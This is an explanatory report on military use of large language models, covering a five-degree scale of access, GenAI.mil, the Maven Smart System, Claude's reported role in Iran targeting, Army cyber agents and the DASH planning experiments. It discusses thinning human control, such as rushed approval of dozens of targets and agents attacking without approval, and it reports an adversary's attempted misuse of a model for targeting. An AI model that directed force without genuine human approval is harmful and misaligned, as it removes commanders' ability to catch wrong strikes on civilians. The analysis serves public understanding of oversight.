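# Should Large Language Models Have Access to Weapons and Military Systems? Reliability, Human Control and the Cybersecurity of Defence Institutions

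## What a language model is and what access to a military system means

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which can answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Armed forces now use them too. The US Defense Department offers commercial models to its staff through a portal called GenAI.mil, and closer to combat, US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and manage targeting. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much further military use should go. Much of the disagreement depends on what "access" means, because the same model may summarise a manual or send a drone to its target, depending on the systems it is connected to.

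### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence of tokens, it calculates how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Puscas's primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, *Large Language Models and International Security*, gives the example of a sentence that begins "United Nations is an", for which the model rates "international organization" as the most likely ending.

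The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict the next token in text collected mostly from the public internet, compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. One open collection that Puscas cites holds 30 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model on example instructions paired with good responses. People also rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model learns to imitate those rankings, and its scores guide further training of the first.

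The basic procedure does not check a finished sentence against the state of the world, so a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement that it presents as fact. A model can also give different answers to the same question. When Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses, its suggestions changed from one day to another for no apparent reason, which they considered a major concern for any military application. Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is far less capable than current models. But software usually picks among the probable tokens partly at random, which causes this variation in newer models too.

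A model's training data also ends at some date, so it does not include last night's patrol reports. Developers address this with retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. An officer who asks which bridges on a route can carry a 60-tonne tank then gets an answer that draws on the engineers' reports. Puscas notes that retrieval reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. The answer can also depend heavily on which passages the search finds.

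### From text to action

On its own, a language model only outputs text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a database search or a program that sends messages. The developers describe the tools in the model's input. To use a tool, the model outputs its name and the details of the request, such as a search of the sensor log for one valley after 2 a.m. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the software stops it.

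A language model's access to a military system consists of what the model can read and what its output can cause. Both depend on the surrounding software, especially on which tools that software will run without a person's confirmation.

The network a model runs on largely determines what it can read. Unclassified networks carry routine work, such as personnel files and travel bookings, while classified networks carry secrets, run apart from the public internet and are open only to staff with a security clearance. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the US military's manual for attacking unplanned targets, is split between the two. Its public description directs readers to appendices on SIPR, the US network for secret material.

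Who controls a model depends partly on who has its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and retrain it, and nobody can easily monitor what they do with it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may use the model and on what terms. An army can itself install an open-weight model on an isolated network, but it needs a contract with the supplier to install a closed one there.

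### The targeting cycle, with one launcher

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, from noticing a possible target to checking the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, lists six steps for unplanned targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff plan attacks on targets they know about in advance more slowly, normally 72 to 96 hours ahead. In an invented example of an unplanned target, a radar satellite passes over a wooded valley, and image-recognition software marks a long vehicle that could be a missile launcher or a timber lorry.

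In the find step, staff decide whether the mark deserves a closer look. A language model could search the night's intercepted radio messages and informants' reports for the name of the valley and give the analyst a short summary. To fix the target, staff must establish what the vehicle is and exactly where it is, which may mean diverting a surveillance drone from other work. A model could draft the request for the drone and summarize on one page what the radar, the radio traffic and the drone's camera have each shown.

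Sensors do most of the tracking. If the vehicle drives into a tunnel and the drone loses it, staff have to fix its position again and perhaps find it again. A language model adds little here beyond searching older logs for the depot the vehicle came from.

The target step involves the most paperwork and, according to the Air Force, can also take the longest. Staff check the position against a list of places that nobody may strike. They apply the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. A model could draft nearly all of this paperwork, including the summary that the approving officer reads. If the summary omits a farmhouse 150 metres from the launcher, the officer may never learn of it.

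In the engage step, staff confirm that the vehicle is hostile and send the order to the weapon's crew, who must receive and understand it. A model could put the order into the standard format, and an agent connected to the weapon's control software could send it. In the assessment that follows, a model could read the pilot's report and draft a recommendation on whether to attack again. A mistake in that recommendation could lead to a second strike on a wreck with rescuers around it.

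So a language model could shape most of this attack without any connection to the missile that ends it.

### Five degrees of access

It helps to sort military uses by how much stands between the model's output and an attack.

| Degree of access | Example of a task | What stands between the output and an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Office work | Condense a 300-page maintenance manual into a checklist | The output feeds no attack directly |
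| 2. Intelligence analysis | Translate a night's radio messages and pick out those about the valley | Analysts, planners and a commander |
| 3. Targeting and operational planning | Rank the launcher against 20 other possible targets and propose an aircraft and a time | A commander's choice among the proposals, and a crew |
| 4. Directing weapons with a person approving each attack | Assign a drone to the launcher, plot its route and hold it until an officer confirms | One confirmation |
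| 5. Selecting and attacking targets with no such approval | Search the valley for six hours and attack any launcher there | Nothing, unless somebody steps in |

The degrees describe what a model is permitted to do, regardless of its skill. A very capable model may do only office work, while a poor one may direct drones if somebody connects it to them. Changing one setting, which controls whether the software waits for confirmation before it runs the tool, can move an agent from the fourth degree to the fifth.

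Agents that carry out cyber operations fit the same scale. An agent that checks an army's own software for flaws does support work, though it has deep access to the systems it protects. Sorting files from an enemy's computer is intelligence analysis, and drafting a plan to disable an air-defence network is operational planning. An agent that breaks into that network itself takes the place of a weapon, and the key question is whether a person approves each intrusion. Cyber operations require unusually few steps between text and action, because code is text and the model's output can be the attack.

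American rules, however, treat the two cases differently. The U.S. Air Force applies its six steps to nonlethal means as well as bombs. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main US policy on weapons that act by themselves, excludes cyberspace capabilities. The directive would therefore not cover an agent that attacked networks without approval, even though that agent would be at the top of the scale.

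### Language models and other weapon software

Most of the software that people have in mind when they speak of "AI weapons", such as image-recognition and guidance software, is not a language model. Image-recognition software learns from labelled pictures and outputs a label and a position, such as a tank in the upper left of the image. Guidance software takes a position and steers towards it. Neither needs to produce a sentence. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 did not require a language model either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes how operators chose target groups on Russian airfields from their screens. The drones could then correct their flight after losing the radio signal, pick out targets by onboard computer vision and detonate on impact.

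Some autonomous weapons hardly use AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, seeks out and destroys radar transmitters. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons by their reliance on sensor processing in place of human input, which covers the Harpy. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous, since a remote pilot may make every decision about force.

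The same confusion appears in the research literature. Johansson and Riihonen quote an earlier paper in which ChatGPT, asked for its own military uses, gave a list that included missile guidance and swarm combat. Johansson and Riihonen concluded that many of the items were tasks for machine learning in general. The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because a test in which a vision system mistakes a bus for a troop carrier is little evidence of how well a language model summarises intercepted messages, and vice versa.

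The separation may not last. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) describes three ways in which language models could enter weapons themselves. Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, could describe how the people and objects in a scene relate to each other, whereas older vision software only names them one by one. A model could turn a spoken order into a plan or into code that a robot executes. It could also help a weapon change its plan in situations its designers did not foresee. Boulanin judged the models of the time too unreliable for critical weapon software and expected them to arrive first in maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis. Models have improved a great deal since April 2025, but better answers on average do not resolve his other objection, that nobody has formal methods for establishing how reliable such a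 model will be in situations outside its tests.

### Where decision support ends

A decision-support system gives a commander information or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. US policy also recognises a semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) observes that the US directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must select those targets or groups.

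If an officer picks out a particular launcher and sends a drone to destroy it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the officer orders the drone to destroy any launcher in the valley, the drone selects the target, so the weapon is autonomous. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that discusses these weapons at the United Nations, likewise does not exclude a system from that category just because an operator sets the target's parameters.

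There is less agreement on whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by how troops use it. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a September 2026 session, the chair of the expert group explained that its wording is based on capability, whatever the system's designers intended. Just Security also gives weight to use. It cites the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, says can run a whole mission by itself, but which reportedly attacks only after an operator has made the final decision. The Altius may well be autonomous in capability, but it is semi-autonomous in use.

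Language models that advise commanders mostly fall outside both tests because they don't fire weapons. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and execute steps for a headquarters would fall. Yet such a system can determine who is attacked. If a model sends an officer 80 proposed targets in an hour, the officer has an average of 45 seconds to review each one. If the officer approves them all, the model has in effect selected the targets, even though the records show 80 human decisions. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question, but a definition based only on whether a human gave approval would treat such cases the same as careful review.

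*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) would deal with the problem by dropping the approval test. It proposes extra oversight wherever machine learning with some degree of autonomy contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. This would cover the officer with 80 targets. Depending on how regulators read "contributes", it might also cover a model that only summarises radio messages for an analyst, which would be a serious drawback.

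Military planners are considering looser supervision, in which the machine acts and a person watches. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, reports that a revised US targeting doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. If this arrangement came to cover attacks themselves, it would belong to the fifth degree of access, because an attack would go ahead if the person watching did nothing.

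The dispute over access thus comes down to five separate questions, and a "no" to one of them does not settle the others:

1. For office work, does a language model save staff enough time to justify the errors it introduces and the information it might expose?
2. For intelligence analysis, do analysts who work from a model's summaries reach a more accurate picture than analysts who spend the same time without it?
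3. For targeting and operational planning, are a model's proposals accurate and restrained enough to act on, and can a commander still see what they leave out?
4. For directing weapons with approval, can the person who approves each attack recognise a wrong one in the time available, and will the agent do only what that person approved?
5. For attacks without approval, can anyone show that a language model distinguishes lawful targets reliably while an enemy is trying to deceive it, and who answers for the attack if it fails?

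## Where armed forces already use language models

Public evidence that armed forces use language models is strongest for office work and much weaker for drones and missiles, where "AI" often means image recognition. More than a million US defence staff have used language models for paperwork, intelligence agencies run them on secret networks, and the software US forces used to manage targets in the war with Iran included one. AI agents have also taken on roles in cyber operations, including attacks, though people still check their work.

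### Office work on GenAI.mil

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini models. It intended the portal for more than 3 million troops, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Anthropic's Claude was due to follow, but a dispute over contract terms kept it out. ChatGPT, after months of security testing, and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

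All three models are approved for Impact Level 5, the department's term for information that is sensitive but not secret, so staff could upload a list of spare parts but not intercepted radio messages. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which launched the portal, offers it to all military, civilian and contract employees. The military version of ChatGPT lets users chat, work with files, group their work into projects and set up custom versions for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. The department expects staff to use it for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

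The number of users grew from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research and engineering, as reported in ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The June figure is over 40 percent of a workforce of about 3.5 million, but it may count somebody who tried the portal once the same as somebody who works in it all day. Staff have not always had a free choice about using it. Collins (2026) notes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that the Pentagon mandated the portal's use. One official told Vincent (2026), for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that subordinates may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

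Much of the work is administrative. At a public event quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael described loading his papers into a model and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Those figures are his own estimate and don't measure the report's accuracy. Army recruiters have a chatbot named Staff Sgt. Star, which searches approved guidance to answer questions such as which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* also describes an agent that cut the time needed to write incident reports for the football World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to the officer who leads the team that built it.

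Some users find the portal much less useful than the tools they have at home. An official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official said that GenAI.mil had no API (a connection through which other programs can send requests to the model) and that users could not build agents or use the model inside an email inbox. But in July, members of the GenAI.mil task force trained sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, and the task force lists GenAI.mil among the platforms on which it builds tools for units. The official may have been describing an ordinary account, without the help that selected units receive. Most of the 1.5 million staff in Michael's figure probably have a chatbot rather than an agent.

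Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy in January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The strategy set new timelines for AI development, required the department to measure what AI contributes to its missions and called for an "AI first" force in every component. It also changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", which the department had introduced as its approach to making systems safe and trustworthy. Responsible AI now also means choosing models that come without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

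Hegseth gave the reasoning in a speech at SpaceX the same month. As quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), he argued that moving too slowly would endanger the country more than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. The strategy applies to the whole department, including the people who choose targets, and the trade-off is harder to accept for their work than for a travel form.

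### Intelligence work and the classified contracts

US intelligence agencies had their own models before GenAI.mil existed. The CIA built Osiris, which all 18 US intelligence agencies use to summarise large amounts of publicly available material. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put its ChatDIA model on the government's top-secret network. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (2026) describes both tools, but it is a trade article that also advertises an industry conference, so it is better evidence that they exist than that they work well. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said that the agency will add "AI coworkers" to its analysts' software to help with drafting and editing, but that they will not do the analysts' thinking for them.

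The Defense Department bought wider access to language models in July 2025 through contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The terms were not public until The Intercept sued for the records and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) found that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and automated decision-making.

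So combat was among the purposes from the beginning, despite the bland announcements of the time. What became of each prototype is harder to trace. Biddle reports that they formed the basis of the tools now on the department's classified networks, but only one of the released contracts, OpenAI's, covers such a deployment. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher whom Biddle interviewed, goes further and sees engineers working with the military on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her reading of the word "warfighting" is reasonable, but the redactions make it hard to confirm for any particular product.

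Claude was the first model on the classified networks. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would offer it there through Palantir's software, and for over a year the department had no real alternative. SpaceX (now the owner of xAI), OpenAI and Google reached agreements for classified networks in 2026, after the department's relations with Anthropic broke down. Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September, and the work on Palantir's Maven had moved months earlier.

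### The Maven Smart System, step by step

Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in using software to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. A platform called the Maven Smart System grew out of the project. The best public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It draws on video demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

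Suppose that the long vehicle in the wooded valley, the possible missile launcher, turns up again, and that the staff have Maven.

Maven first collects data from many sources. US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, connected its version to 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Maven also holds the positions of friendly forces and information about where civilians are.

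Image-recognition software searches the pictures and draws a yellow box around anything it classes as a potential target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label. The box then appears on a map with whatever the other sensors have recorded nearby. Staff used to gather this information from separate systems, sometimes by carrying printouts from one terminal to another. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, counted eight or nine such systems in March 2026 and "six, eight, ten" in September (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so the number is evidently rough.

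When an officer selects the vehicle, a recommendation algorithm lists and ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it. The officer can compare their time to strike, distance and fuel, then choose one, order the attack and watch the result. Stanley showed the sequence at a Palantir event. He narrowed a list of potential targets to one car in a parking lot and described the next steps as "Left click, right click, left click", according to Awesome Capital (2026), a blog. The demonstration also combined satellite images with a flight-tracking feed.

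None of these steps needs a language model. Maven reaches its language models through a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir's documents describe a tool that answers questions about files the user uploads, another that gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools, and a third that lets staff build functions based on a language model without writing code. Another feature supports secret office work with a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

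Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, described uses closer to targeting. He told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image software, and can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible responses. In the valley, a model might find that similar vehicles had left the same depot on three earlier nights, and suggest watching the depot instead of the road. Finding the pattern is intelligence analysis, but suggesting what to watch is operational planning, the third degree of access. An officer who reads both in one paragraph may not notice the shift from analysis to planning.

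Palantir's demonstrations suggest how this would look. An analyst asks an assistant what kind of enemy unit has appeared and has it send a surveillance drone. The assistant then offers several responses, such as an airstrike or a ground team. After a commander chooses one, the assistant maps a route and assigns jamming equipment to disrupt the enemy's communications. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* summarises several of these steps. The best-known demonstration, from 2023, showed an imaginary scenario with features that Palantir planned to build. It fits Batir's account, but it is a sales video and cannot establish what a headquarters does in practice.

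The published figures also do not isolate the model's contribution. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the figure without explaining how the agency measured it.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the number at roughly 80,000 a year later, but it extrapolates that figure from a claim by Palantir, the supplier, that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line. The department then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts, according to The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026),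 which cites DefenseScoop.

### Venezuela and Iran

News organisations have linked Claude to two American operations in 2026. The first was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, early in the year. CSIS could connect Claude only to an "unspecified Palantir system" in that raid. Summarising intercepted calls for the planners and planning the assault itself would involve very different degrees of access, and the reports do not show whether Claude did either.

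The evidence on Iran is better because several officials and executives have spoken about Maven under their own names. The United States and Israel began their attack on 28 February 2026, and US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Fortune (2026) in March, "It's our stack that runs the LLMs." Michael has acknowledged that the department then depended on a single AI supplier for its classified work. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes a Central Command spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, who told Bloomberg that the AI in use, of which Maven was only a part, "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". These statements leave little doubt that Claude was running inside Maven when the war began, but they do not show what anyone asked it.

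The public depends on anonymous sources for details of how the US used a language model to identify targets in Iran. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) relays their accounts from the Washington Post. Two sources said that, during preparations for the attack, Maven and Claude together generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied exact coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. One of them said the combination had reduced weeks of battle planning to near real time. Two sources also described daily use across much of the military. According to the same account, the system also analysed the results of strikes. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the newspaper, and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

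If the sources are right, this was targeting support, the third degree of access, in a major war. But they described what the two systems did together. Exact coordinates normally come from sensors and image software. Ranking targets by importance is a more likely job for a language model, because it means weighing written intelligence about what each site does. The sources did not say whether commanders followed the ranking or treated it as one list among several.

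Some of the coverage goes well beyond this evidence. NDTV's headline says that "Claude-Backed Maven" fired 900 strikes in 12 hours, although the article says that people gave the orders. The article also wrongly describes Maven as built on top of Claude. Project Maven was seven years old when Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership, and the department has since replaced Claude but kept Maven.

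The number of strikes is fairly well established. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that, after three weeks, US forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after one month, or about 430 a day. But these figures cover the whole campaign. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven had performed, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of those strikes depended on a language model or how many would have happened without one.

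Claude's role in the war was also temporary. Hours before the first strikes, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to remove them. Michael, who was in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. If the switch went as he described, Maven no longer uses the model described in the reporting from February and March, and that model's successes and mistakes don't necessarily carry over to its replacements.

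### Cyber agents, drones and the GAO's ten projects

Cyber operations are the clearest public case of agents with a role in attack. Army Cyber Command began developing agents in April 2026 for a few specialist jobs, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. It has since planned a full team of agents to protect networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that the command was applying agents to missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

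Eubank said that all of this work currently has a human in the loop and that the agents check in with their human teams daily. A daily check is probably enough for an agent that sorts log files, but it would come too late for one that breaks into an enemy's network, since the intrusion would be over by then. Eubank did not say which kind of check applies to attacks. If a person approves each intrusion, the agents are at the fourth degree of access. The command intends to give the agents more independence as they prove reliable, and to decide for each task whether it still needs a person. For defence, the Army is already paying companies under Project Griffin to develop agents that detect and respond to malicious activity on its networks by themselves.

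Other cyber uses are less directly tied to attacks. The GenAI.mil task force says an agent it built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, says a Marine has explored using language models to automate security tests of new equipment. The system for these tests is meant to work on classified networks with no outside connection.

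For physical weapons, the most useful official record is the GAO review from October. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and its summary mentions automatic target recognition and agents among them. AiF's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники* lists seven of the projects. AiF is a Russian news site and a poor authority on American weapons, but its article summarises a public US document and agrees with GAO's general description.

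| Organisation | Project, as AiF describes it | Does it use a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Command, with Johns Hopkins University | Agents that bring data from several sources into one interface | Yes |
| Marine Corps | A network of agents to help battalions and small units decide what to do in heavy fighting, when short of supplies and cut off from command | Probably, since it consists of agents, but AiF does not say |
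| Army | Sensors on the planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle that spot and track enemy drones | None mentioned |
| Navy | Target recognition on uncrewed vessels | None mentioned |
| Special Operations Command | CHAOS, software that lets air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously | None mentioned |
| Intelligence agencies | Automatic search for military objects in satellite images and video, already in use | None mentioned |
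| Space Force | Tracking of objects in orbit, including telling disguised weapons from debris | None mentioned |

The two projects built from agents help people understand a situation or decide what to do, while the projects on vehicles and vessels recognise objects. AiF's description of CHAOS, the project closest to a swarm, includes no language model. The drones in Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb relied on computer vision and did not need one either. The Marine Corps network deserves the most attention. It gives advice, which would normally put it at the third degree, but a battalion that has lost contact with its headquarters has nobody else to ask, and its officers will have little time to question the advice.

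Six of the ten people running the projects told GAO that their offices had identified risks in operational use. Four said no requirements for their project matched the department's Responsible AI principles. Seven said somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, before GenAI.mil and Hegseth's strategy, although GAO's descriptions of the projects were current to March 2026. KJZZ reports that some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may explain part of the respondents' uncertainty. GAO warned against generalising from ten cases. The department had counted 378 by February 2026 and believed the true total was higher.

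Maven already links drones to language models, but data passes only from the drones to the models. In March 2026, Palantir described how detections from drone sensors can pass into Maven and on to an agent, which then produces insights and recommends next steps. Officers can also send orders through Maven by requesting a strike from the same screen. An agent would need permission to use that function before it could direct a weapon, and this permission would move it from the third degree of access to at least the fourth.

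### Allies and adversaries

CSIS reports that NATO allies use the American Maven Smart System, but does not say which of the system's language-model tools they receive. Israel fought alongside the United States in Iran, but the accounts of Maven and Claude in that campaign describe American use and are not evidence of what Israeli planners used.

Iran's case is different because it involves a commercial model and no military contract. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026). This description doesn't establish that the adversary was part of Iran's armed forces or that Claude helped. Still, both sides in the war appear to have turned to Anthropic's model for targeting, the US through a classified network and the Iran-linked adversary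 through a commercially available product.

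## The case for access: speed, volume and competition

Armed forces and their suppliers give five main reasons for wider access. Staff receive more material than they can read. A headquarters that plans faster can beat a slower one. Rivals will use the models whatever the United States does. People make mistakes, especially when tired. Better information could spare civilians. These reasons don't all support the same degree of access, and much of the evidence for them comes from software that may not have contained a language model.

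### More reports than staff can read

Much of a defence ministry's information is in text and images that nobody has organised into a database. Staff at each level have to read it, summarise it and pass it up to the next. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, argue that commanders can therefore decide no faster than their staff can read, and that automatic summaries at every level would transform defence organisations. They also want models to turn plain questions into database queries, so that an analyst who cannot program could ask, for example, how many lorries left a depot each night in June.

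The premise is hard to dispute, given how many sources feed Maven. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with Anthropic's model) described sitting at a battle manager's screen during an Air Force experiment as "an eye-opening experience", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). There is also decent evidence that models can help. Caballero and Jenkins cite a study in which several models summarised news articles about as well as people did, and an Air Force case in which a model took 10 minutes to do a task that usually takes days of staff time. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much better.

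Suppliers promise more than saved reading time. Alex Karp of Palantir has called his company's Artificial Intelligence Platform "a weapon that will allow you to win". *In War and Society, Large Language Models Are What We Make of Them* (Jensen, Atalan and Reynolds, 2024), which quotes him, argues more cautiously that models can help staff through the mass of information that overwhelms them in a crisis, provided that each model has a narrow and clearly defined job.

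The main objection is that a summary can omit what matters most, as in the example of the farmhouse near the launcher. News articles are an easy test because journalists usually put the main facts at the top, but in a night of intercepted radio messages, the line that matters may be a driver's complaint about a flat tyre.

A fair test would give two groups of analysts the same reports and the same amount of time, let only one group use a model, and score both against what happened. Research with military staff has begun. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, 2026) drew on volunteer military analysts and Brazilian Air Force funding. But the US agencies that use these models every day have not released such a comparison from their own work, so the volume argument still depends on civilian tests and estimates of hours saved.

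### The DASH experiments

A slow headquarters risks responding to a situation that has already changed. In 2025, the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to test whether software could speed up planning. Companies and Air Force programmers supplied the tools, and military crews worked through simulated combat with unclassified data.

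In the first experiment, described in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, a mixed US and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. That order may have made the tools look better than they were, since the staff had more practice by the second run. The second experiment covered only the decision of which weapon to use against an identified target. According to Henley in the official Air Force article *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, developers watched crews work unaided, built tools to help them, and then compared people working alone with people using the tools.

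The third experiment required whole plans, which the Air Force calls courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had an hour to plan responses to unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea.

| Experiment | People alone | Software, or people using it | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | One run without AI, as the baseline | Decisions seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions | Software about as error-prone as people |
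| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software about as error-prone as people, though one tool was only about 70 percent valid |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, with 48 percent of plans viable | Under a minute | 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable |

The Air Force released these as headline results, and they are not fully consistent. Claude's figures for DASH-2 imply that the software produced a set of plans 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a figure of sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The two officers may have been describing different tools or timing different things, but the software was much faster by either figure.

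Its accuracy is harder to judge. Claude said that the plans in DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, reports his example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer in a hurry could easily miss that. Two of the companies' tools also produced more than 6,000 solutions each for about 20 problems, or roughly 300 per problem. A crew could not read 300 options in the middle of a battle, so in practice it would look at the few that the software ranked highest. The published results do not show how many of those were valid.

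DASH-3 produced the most impressive number, but Ohlund himself gave most of the reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reformatted every spreadsheet in the briefing package so that its software could read them. Producing plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that troops could carry out, and Ohlund considered none of the companies' six tools ready for use.

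The test also compared the best of several tools with a single figure for all the people, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores. Weather was the cause in Claude's example from DASH-2. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that weather entered the simulation only when organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield. The 97 percent is therefore poor evidence that the tools had learned to keep infrared weapons out of cloud.

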